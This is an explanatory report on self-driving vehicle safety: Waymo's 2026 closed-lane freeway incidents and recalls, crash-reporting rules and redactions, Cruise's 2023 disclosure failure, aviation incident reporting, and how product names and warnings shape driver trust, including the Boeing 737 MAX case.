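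Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 11 April 2026 one of its taxis drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven taxis in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his taxi sped up inside a construction zone that month while police chased it.

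Waymo stopped its freeway service and filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles on 17 June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version Waymo updated on 2 July, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. The software update was meant to make the cars better at recognising such zones, give the zones priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also arranged more help from remote assistants.

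The cars received the update between 16 and 29 June. According to the filing, Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, but Holt (2026) didn't report the return until 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Both dates may be right if Waymo started without public passengers or with very few cars, though the filing doesn't show whether it did.

The incidents began again in the autumn:

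| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three taxis enter a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A taxi tries to pass Highway Patrol cars that are deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo tightens its limits on freeway driving |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
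| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo halts freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new closed-lane recall |

The state's dates differ from the recall's because the state chose two examples to justify its order, while Waymo counted every closed-lane incident since 1 October. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report, quotes the state on the events of 5 and 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the totals of eight and three incidents from the recall documents. The three taxis near Burlingame presumably belong to the first eight, not to the three incidents of 9 November. It is less clear whether the Interstate 280 incident counts, because the police were slowing traffic there and had not closed a lane, though the taxi drove briefly on the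 shoulder.

The incidents of 9 November came three days after Waymo had changed its limits to reduce this risk, as Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed the recall. The taxis were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California wants evidence that the taxis can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but has given no date for a decision.

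Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, links the trouble to Waymo's move towards end-to-end AI, which learns to drive from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Clubic reports his view that such software has trouble with details like a gap between two cones. Koopman is an outsider, and Waymo's June filing neither confirms nor rules out his explanation. Any such mistake is more serious at high speed. A taxi at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it could be deep inside a construction zone before a remote assistant answers.

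### A low average and a repeated failure

The closed-lane incidents are consistent with Waymo's crash statistics, which count only crashes on surface streets. Even if the statistics included freeways, they would not count a taxi that drove through a construction zone without hitting anyone.

Waymo has reported 24 closed-lane incidents, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. The average would also have barely changed if every one had caused an injury and Waymo had added them to its total. The number of injury crashes would have risen from about 183 to 207, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%. Serious crashes are so rare that 24 more would have lowered the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 53%.

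An average crash rate can hide a specific danger when the dangerous situation makes up very little of the driving. For example, a self-driving taxi might be five times safer than a human driver on ordinary roads but 100 times more dangerous in construction zones, which make up one mile in 10,000. If human drivers are equally safe in both places, the taxi's overall crash rate would still be 79% lower than theirs. Most people would be safer sharing the road with the taxi than with a human driver, but construction workers would be in more danger.

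In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, considers automated vehicles safer than human drivers but says they often fail to understand context. Koopman welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before. The two opinions are compatible because a fleet with a good safety record can still have one behaviour that justifies a restriction.

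### Why a software fix needs its own proof

Waymo's overall record can't show whether a particular fix has worked. That requires measuring how often the cars make the mistake per encounter, for example per closed lane they approach or per school bus that stops near them. The cars drive many miles between such encounters, so the evidence builds up slowly.

In a hypothetical example, a freeway fleet encounters five lane closures a day and mistakenly enters one in every 100. An update cuts this to one in 500. Over the next two months, the fleet encounters about 300 closures and has a 55% chance of entering none of them, in which case its developers might conclude that they had solved the problem. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake, or 600 days of driving.

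Something similar may have happened on the real freeways. The recall's list of new incidents begins on 1 October, two months after the public return. If there were no earlier ones, the June update would have looked successful throughout August and September.

Waymo can test its software on closures much faster in simulation and on a track than on public roads, but only with cone arrangements that its engineers think of or have recorded. Taxis that enter the same closure are not independent tests. Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days, so the software may have failed at only a few places, with several cars involved at each.

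In the school-bus inquiry, the fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards lasted a year. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 24 in the second, the monthly number would have fallen from ten to two. The fleet also grew, so the rate per encounter would have fallen further. To measure the change, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses before and after the update. Even a large reduction may not be enough, because the company promised in its recall that the cars would stay put until the bus had finished its stop.

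An update can also create new problems, as the one that caused the school-bus fault did. If the software now ranks construction zones above other freeway hazards, it might brake hard for a single stray cone in an open lane while a truck is close behind.

Keeping the taxis off freeways is much easier to verify than a software fix, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. A narrower restriction is less certain to work, as the three incidents on 9 November showed. Limits that depend on knowing where the closures are will fail when a road crew closes a lane that isn't on the map. However, a full ban may send the taxis on longer routes through city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

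### What other operators' data can support

Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim that their driverless cars are safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Waymo's results can't support those claims, because the companies use different software and sensors and drive in different areas. Testing each claim requires that company's own crash counts and mileage, and a benchmark for the places where it drives.

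The crash reports that US operators must send to NHTSA can't be used to calculate a crash rate without mileage data, and they include trivial contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Most reports about driver-assistance systems concern Tesla, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile. Those cars also have a human driver, so their record is weak evidence of how safe a Tesla would be without one.

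*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) takes a more careful approach to the reports from all operators of automated driving systems. It compares their mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which requires no mileage data, and it acknowledges that this comparison cannot measure crash rates. Waymo's figures show that a type of crash can have a larger share than it does among human drivers even when its rate is lower. Front-to-rear collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's, but Waymo's rate of these collisions is 48% lower than expected. Their share is larger because the rates of other types are reduced much more, by 96% for injury crashes at intersections.

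A small fleet can soon provide useful evidence about minor injuries but not about serious ones. At Waymo's average benchmark rate, human drivers would have nearly four injury crashes in a million miles, so a company that had none over that distance would have good evidence that its rate is lower. It would have almost no evidence about serious injuries, because human drivers would have about an 81% chance of driving a million miles without a serious-injury crash. The company would need about 14 million miles without one to show at 95% confidence that its serious-injury crash rate is lower than theirs.

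## What do regulators and the public get to know?

Outsiders learn about a driverless car's mistakes mainly from the company that runs it. If a driverless taxi enters a closed lane at night and comes out undamaged, the only full record is in the company's logs. US regulators can demand parts of that record, and companies can choose to publish more.

| Channel | What the company reports | How soon | What outsiders can read |
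|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Crashes with the system on at the time or shortly before | Five days if serious, otherwise by the middle of the next month | Everything except personal details and up to three confidential fields |
| Recall filings | A safety defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy | Five working days after the company decides there is a defect | The filing, but not always the supporting documents |
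| California's reports | Collisions and, in tests, system failures | Varies by report | What the state publishes, minus trade secrets |
| Voluntary safety reports and data pages | Whatever the company chooses | No deadline | Whatever the company publishes |

### The federal crash order

NHTSA has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies if the automated driving system was on during a crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five calendar days to report the crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report lesser crashes by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated vehicle hit something, or if no other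 vehicle was involved. Makers of Level 2 driver assistance must report only crashes that meet the five-day criteria, and for them a tow alone doesn't qualify.

The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if only through an allegation in a news story or lawsuit, so the reports arrive early and partly unverified. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

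Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. In the narrative, they are supposed to mark only the words that are secret. These are the fields an outsider would most want to read. If a taxi hit a parked van in fog, the public file could show the date, the city and the damage without showing whether the taxi was designed to drive in fog or whether it braked.

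In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it is for now. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it declined requests to collect mileage, near misses and independently verified data. It considers the order an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also explains that it can't share the confidential fields with state governments. The reporting duty ends in 2028 unless NHTSA turns the order into a permanent regulation, which it plans to do.

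NHTSA refused to require reporting of near misses and mileage mainly because of the burden on companies. It estimates that complying with the whole order takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, about the work of ten full-time employees spread over more than 100 companies. Reporting near misses could add a lot to that, because someone would have to define them and search the logs for them. Reporting mileage would add very little, since any company that runs a taxi fleet already knows how far its vehicles drive.

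The order also defines a crash as a physical impact. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in Waymo's November recall met that definition, because the taxis hit nothing. A company also wouldn't have to report a hundred taxis stopping across a city, as happened in Wuhan, unless something ran into one of them.

### Fourteen crashes in how many miles?

Tesla reported 14 crashes for about the first seven months of its robotaxi service in Austin, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Readers of the federal reports can't tell how far the fleet had driven, so they can't calculate a crash rate. Fourteen crashes would be 28 per million miles if the fleet had driven 500,000 miles, but 2.8 per million if it had driven 5 million.

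Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The $1,000 threshold took effect in June 2025, so a company's count could have fallen that summer even if its cars had not improved. NHTSA warns on its crash-data page that, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Counts also depend on what operators detect, so a company that learns of every scraped mirror will report more crashes than one that hears only about the large ones.

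Waymo's data page fills the gap for one company by listing its crashes together with its miles. But Waymo could stop publishing at any time, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its most persistent recent problem occurred. NHTSA has also invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments since 2017, but it doesn't approve them or require any particular figures. Waymo's safety papers describe its duplicate brakes without giving their failure rate. If companies publish mostly when the results are favorable, the public record will make the industry look better than it is.

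### Why California dropped disengagement reports

For years California required annual reports of disengagements, mostly takeovers by test drivers. Journalists turned them into league tables of miles per takeover.

A company can improve its reported takeover rate without improving its car. Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban roads, and its drivers take over once in 20,000 miles. Another tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, which happens once in 2,000 miles. The first looks ten times better, though the second may have the better software and is probably learning more per mile. The second company could improve its rate within a week by telling its drivers to wait one more second before they intervene. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers 13 metres in that second, so the company would get a better rate by making its tests more dangerous. The takeover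 rate also provides no information about a taxi service without test drivers, because nobody is there to take over.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department removed its earlier reports on test drivers taking over from the system because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Those reports mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with serious ones. Companies must now report only takeovers made because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably.

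The new count should contain less noise, but it still depends on the company's judgement. If a driver takes the wheel because the software has mistaken wet concrete for open road, no part has broken. An engineer could log the takeover as a failure or as a precaution, and logging it as a precaution keeps it out of the report. The state would need to check a sample of unreported takeovers to know how companies are classifying them.

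This change is part of a larger set of rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and service in 2018. According to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, all companies face stricter requirements for permits, safety cases and reporting, and companies can apply for heavy-truck permits for the first time. The rules do not change the separate reporting duties that the state's utilities commission places on robotaxi services.

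Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that the rules set standards for remote staff and allow emergency zones that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. The state can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a zone. Restrictions let the state respond in proportion, as in November, when it banned Waymo from freeways but the company's city service continued.

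A company in California may report to two state agencies and to NHTSA. NHTSA wants to replace these separate requirements with a single national system, which would save companies some duplicate work. But if the national system replaced California's reports and still left out incidents without an impact and the number of miles driven, the public would know less than it does now.

### What Tesla blacked out

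Waymo generally leaves its crash narratives readable in the federal data. Tesla used to ask NHTSA to withhold its narratives, so for months readers could see that its robotaxis had crashed but not how the crashes happened.

Narratives of Tesla's robotaxi crashes became readable in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, describes them. Two robotaxis clipped the mirrors of other vehicles, and one hit a dog, which survived. In at least two crashes, a remote operator seems to have been driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Neither car had passengers.

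The missing narratives had made the crash count misleading in an unexpected way, because anyone who used those two crashes to judge Tesla's software was partly judging its remote drivers. The missing narratives had also hidden Tesla's use of remote driving, which most robotaxi companies avoid.

Tesla's openness has not extended to its driver-assistance system. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two occupied Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged when fatal crashes occurred, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. The Dutch file on the system is also closed to the public. Journalists, including Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, have tried to reconstruct such crashes from other evidence. In November, Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about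 its Cybercab, but the public version of its answer contains no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

NHTSA can read what Tesla withholds from the public, so it can still investigate. But the redactions prevent researchers, insurers and city officials from noticing a pattern that the agency has missed.

Companies generally disclose little about remote assistance. Tesla has told lawmakers that its remote staff can drive the cars. Waymo has not published the number of requests for remote assistance during the San Francisco power cut, or the waiting times. With those two figures and the number of staff on duty, an outsider could use the queueing calculation for remote assistance to estimate how large an emergency the control room could handle.

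### Cruise, 2 October 2023

The best-documented failure to disclose involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. One evening in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also struck her. The human driver fled.

The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one, according to a Cruise statement carried by TipRanks' *GM's Cruise accepts Quinn Emanuel's conclusions on October 2 incident*. Clearing the lane can make sense after a side impact, so the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, seriously injuring her. Engineers can find and correct this kind of technical failure.

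Cruise briefed officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, staff at the briefings played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event, including the dragging. They did not mention the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reports that they preferred to let the video "speak for itself", and that a poor connection kept it from playing in some of the meetings. Cruise sent the video to regulators in the following weeks.

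Some employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that they didn't tell the colleagues who would brief regulators, and that those colleagues found out while watching the video with the officials. Cruise gave journalists an incomplete video and didn't correct the story later, because its leaders were preoccupied with showing that a human driver had hit the woman first. This was true, but regulators more urgently needed to know about the dragging.

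California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to notes on the Quinn Emanuel report by Luu, a software engineer, the department said Cruise had failed to disclose the taxi's forward movement and had shown a video of only part of the accident. Quinn Emanuel's account of the video differs, but they could both be right about what they saw if the connection broke before the dragging appeared. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the report on transmission problems that kept regulators from seeing the dragging. If Cruise had told regulators about it aloud, the quality of the connection would not have mattered.

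Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators in those briefings, but it criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. However, Cruise chose and paid the firm. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

The written reports caused Cruise more legal trouble than the briefings. Its early crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which it mentioned only in its 30-day report. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine in return for deferred prosecution. The admission doesn't contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent, which concerned the oral briefings, but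 the company's summary could easily have left readers thinking its conduct was less serious.

California's utilities commission also imposed a $112,500 penalty on Cruise. Cruise had offered to settle in early January 2024, and a judge told it to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its request, according to a company filing (Cruise, 2024). The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing its permits and regulators' trust did Cruise far more harm. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

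Under today's federal order, Cruise's first report would have been due on 7 October, four days after its staff had watched the video with regulators, so it could hardly have claimed not to know about the dragging. But the dragging would have been described in the report's narrative, and Cruise could have asked NHTSA to keep that description from the public, although it is hard to see how a car's path after a collision could be a trade secret.

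### How late does a recall arrive?

A company must file a recall within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. The law sets no fixed deadline for reaching that decision, and most of the delay occurs there. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo decided on its first closed-lane recall on 8 June 2026, 58 days after the first incident and after 12 more taxis had made the same mistake. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026) gives the date of Waymo's report as 12 June, while The Washington Times gives it as 17 June.

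The recall over police hand signals took longer. The crash occurred on 8 May, and Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, after every car had received the update. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to officers directing traffic. Waymo probably had to report the crash for the federal data much earlier, but that entry would have described a single collision at a junction without showing that thousands of cars shared the same weakness.

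In December 2023, one of Waymo's cars hit a pickup truck on tow. Waymo began updating its fleet that month and filed a recall in February. Waymo (2024) explained that an ordinary recall tells owners to get a repair, whereas this one informed the public of an update already under way. That is more than many software companies do. But a notice that comes after the repair can't help anyone avoid the danger, so this one would have been more useful to people such as Phoenix tow-truck drivers in December.

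The autumn closed-lane incidents raise the question of whether some incidents went undisclosed. Published accounts of the November filing suggest that somewhat fewer than nine of its 11 incidents were new to the public, although some coverage put the number at nine. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that, before the recall, California had already described the three Burlingame taxis and the one that tried to pass a police traffic break.

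The count of nine new incidents is right only if the three Burlingame taxis count as one incident and the traffic break as another. Waymo's summer filing counted each taxi separately. If the November filing did the same, three or four of the incidents were already public, and seven or eight were new. Either way, most of the incidents became public only because Waymo filed a recall, up to seven weeks after they happened. Waymo's silence didn't violate the crash-reporting order, because the taxis hadn't hit anything.

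Companies can reasonably say that they need time to find a cause, because an early explanation may be wrong, but they can announce the hazard before they know the cause. Aviation regulators ordered the A320 remedy in 2025 long before investigators had announced a cause.

### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

Investigators of airliner crashes don't work for the airline or the manufacturer, and usually don't work for the regulator. By international agreement, their purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. They can examine the flight recorders and the manufacturer's design data, and they normally publish a full report. Cruise could at least choose who investigated it, but Airbus couldn't decide what the Australian investigators would reveal about Qantas 72.

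The US National Transportation Safety Board can do the same work on roads. It has opened an investigation, alongside NHTSA's, into the Waymo taxi that hit a child in Santa Monica, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But the board investigates only a small number of road crashes, so the company's account remains the fullest for most incidents.

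Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told its own company, but the warning didn't reach the rest of the industry. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to share such warnings across the industry. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

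A driverless taxi has no pilot to write such a report, but its remote assistants, test drivers and engineers could. At Cruise, some employees knew about the dragging before the officials did. A protected channel might have let them pass this on without going through the people managing the company's image, though they would have needed to realise that their colleagues were leaving the dragging out of what they told officials.

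Reports would be harder to anonymize than in aviation because the US has many airlines but few robotaxi operators. A report about a driverless taxi in a closed lane near Burlingame would identify the company at once, though anonymity could still protect the employee who wrote it.

### Would full disclosure expose secrets and punish honesty?

One argument companies make for keeping details confidential is that competitors would learn how the technology works. That is a good reason to withhold source code, training data or the exact rules a planner uses to choose a gap in traffic, but not what a car did on a public street, where any passer-by could have filmed it. NHTSA notes that police files already contain most of the information on its crash form.

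Tesla's unredacted narratives suggest that disclosure gives competitors little help. They describe incidents involving a fence, a barricade, two mirrors and a dog, details that are embarrassing but of little use to a rival engineer. Waymo has the largest US driverless fleet and presumably a lot to protect, yet it publishes its narratives and mileage. Aircraft makers accept much more disclosure. The Australian report on Qantas Flight 72 disclosed the logic of the flight computers, and Airbus continued to sell the aircraft.

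The other argument is that a company that reports honestly faces bad headlines, lawsuits and investigations, while one that looks less closely at its own logs avoids them. The argument has some merit. Crash counts that don't account for miles driven do penalise the more careful reporter, and nobody outside Waymo would have known about most of the autumn closed-lane incidents if the company had not reported them. Aviation regulators accept this argument for honest mistakes and near misses, so they waive penalties for them.

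This doesn't justify letting companies keep serious crashes quiet. The federal penalties against Cruise were for what it left out of its reports, not for the software's mistake. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, it might still have lost its permits for a while, because the taxi's behaviour was dangerous in itself. It would still have had to fix the software, but it would not have had to answer for a false report.

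## Do warnings about limits change how people use a system?

Companies also disclose limits to users through manuals, training, dashboard messages and product names. For a warning to prevent an accident, the user has to learn the limit, remember it, notice when it applies and act in time. Suppose a driver-assistance system can't follow lanes that road works have shifted. If 90% of drivers learn this, 80% of those remember it, 70% of those notice the shifted lanes and 60% of those take the wheel in time (invented figures), the warning works in about 30% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). Teaching every driver the limit would raise this only to 34%.

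Many drivers never learn the limits correctly. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) cite a study in which many salespeople for six car brands around Boston described safety-critical features inadequately or inaccurately. What a driver has learned in one car may also be wrong in another. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, explains in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car.

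Drivers also forget limits that they never encounter. In a 2015 experiment that Singer and Jenness summarise, 15 people learned to use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, and drove the same route ten times over two months. They tended to forget limits that they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road.

A dashboard display can remind drivers of a system's limits, but only if they understand it. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a test in which 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. Most, with or without training, struggled to understand what was happening when the system had not detected a car ahead because the car was still out of range.

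Even an attentive driver may act too late. In Singer and Jenness's own experiment, the car beeped and flashed a red light as it handed back control, with no advance notice. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to grasp the wheel, but 15 took more than four seconds and the slowest took 12. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers about 107 metres in four seconds and 320 metres in 12.

A warning works only if people read and follow it, so safety engineers rank it below other measures. Under the machinery standard ISO 12100, designers must first remove a hazard through the design if they can, then guard against what remains, and only then rely on information for the user. A guard on a saw protects a tired carpenter who has never opened the manual. Warnings are still necessary for hazards that designers cannot remove or guard against, but they are a poor substitute for a guard the manufacturer could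 have fitted.

### Accurate and flattering descriptions

How a company describes a system affects how much people trust it before they use it. In 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of an adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out potential problems and one added problems that didn't exist. Everyone drove with the system in a simulator three times over six weeks. As Singer and Jenness recount, the groups' beliefs about its abilities differed widely at first but became more accurate. Trust grew among people who had read the accurate or the overly negative description. It fell among those who had read the description that left out problems, and by the end they trusted the system least.

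In a 2018 German simulator study, drivers who had read material promoting trust in a Level 3 system looked away from the road more, responded more slowly to an urgent handover and were more likely to crash.

Singer and Jenness tested the effect on a real road in 2019. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and trained them on Cadillac's Super Cruise. For half the drivers, the training called the system "DriveAssist" and emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. For the others, the training called it "AutonoDrive" and emphasized what it could do. Both versions of the training included the important safety information and nothing false. Each group drove about 31 miles on a freeway.

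| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to vehicles beside the car | 84% | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

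After training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. A driver can therefore know the rule and still overestimate the system, which makes the rule seem less urgent. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using the system.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the photographs, wording and tone of voice differed too. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so more time with hands off the wheel isn't misuse in itself. In the sudden handover, 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group, but the groups did not differ significantly at the four-second limit the researchers tested. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel.

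Driving the car made some mistaken beliefs more common. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve if they had set too high a speed. Afterwards, 62% did. This seems to conflict with the 2013 study, in which experience corrected people's beliefs. A likely explanation is that experience corrects a belief only when the driver encounters the system's limit. Drivers can do this safely in a simulator, but on a road it may lead to a crash.

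Even experiencing a failure may not have a lasting effect on drivers' trust. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) exposed drivers in a simulator to a failure of a Level 3 system. The drivers' trust fell immediately, then fully recovered over time. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a simulator study with five sessions, average trust tended to rise slightly during each drive except the last, when the system failed.

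*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that illustrate this growing confidence. One driver estimated that he drove "maybe a mile" of a 600-mile trip himself, and another felt nervous on returning to manual driving. The interviews can't establish how common such experiences are, but they raise the possibility that drivers, who are supposed to be the system's backup, are getting less practice at driving.

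### What does a name suggest?

*What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. The figure covers several names together, so it doesn't show which of them misled people.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers for IIHS. Each respondent heard the names of two of five Level 2 systems, without the car brands or any other information. Forty-eight percent said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with at most 33% for any other name. With about 800 answers per name, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

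Tesla objected that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners, according to Digital Trends. The objection was reasonable, since owners know much more about their cars than a name. But IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a later survey of about 600 regular users, in which 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 53% of Super Cruise users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

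The names can't fully explain the differences between owners, because people who knew only the names had thought Super Cruise less permissive than Autopilot. Super Cruise's hands-free design and its commercials, in which drivers clap along to a song, probably influenced owners too. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't show how much of the difference came from the product and how much from the people who bought it.

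### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots get far more training than drivers, but training can't prepare them for a function that they don't know exists. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had heavier engines in a new position, which could push the nose too high in some circumstances. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. According to the FAA (2020), a false reading could start this cycle:

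1. The sensor reports too high an angle, and MCAS moves the stabiliser by a fixed amount to push the nose down.
2. The pilot corrects this with an electric switch and releases it.
3. Releasing the switch resets MCAS. Five seconds later it pushes the nose down again, regardless of the stabiliser's position.
4. After several rounds, the pilots can no longer counter the stabiliser with the elevator alone.

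On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

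The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016. AirInsight quotes a report that Boeing asked to remove references to MCAS from the manual hours after this redesign was approved, and that the FAA agreed. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the aircraft's differences small. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reports that Boeing tried to persuade regulators not to require expensive simulator training.

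A cockpit alert was meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Business Jet Traveler reports that about 80% of the fleet had no working alert. It also reports that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assumed four. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA or its customers.

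Better disclosure alone might not have prevented the crashes. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser as an interim measure. Boeing told airlines about MCAS the same month. The second crash came four months later. One case can't show what better information would have achieved, and the crew's knowledge was not the only factor. According to Good Morning America, US investigators found that a barrage of alarms and alerts had probably added to the confusion in both cockpits.

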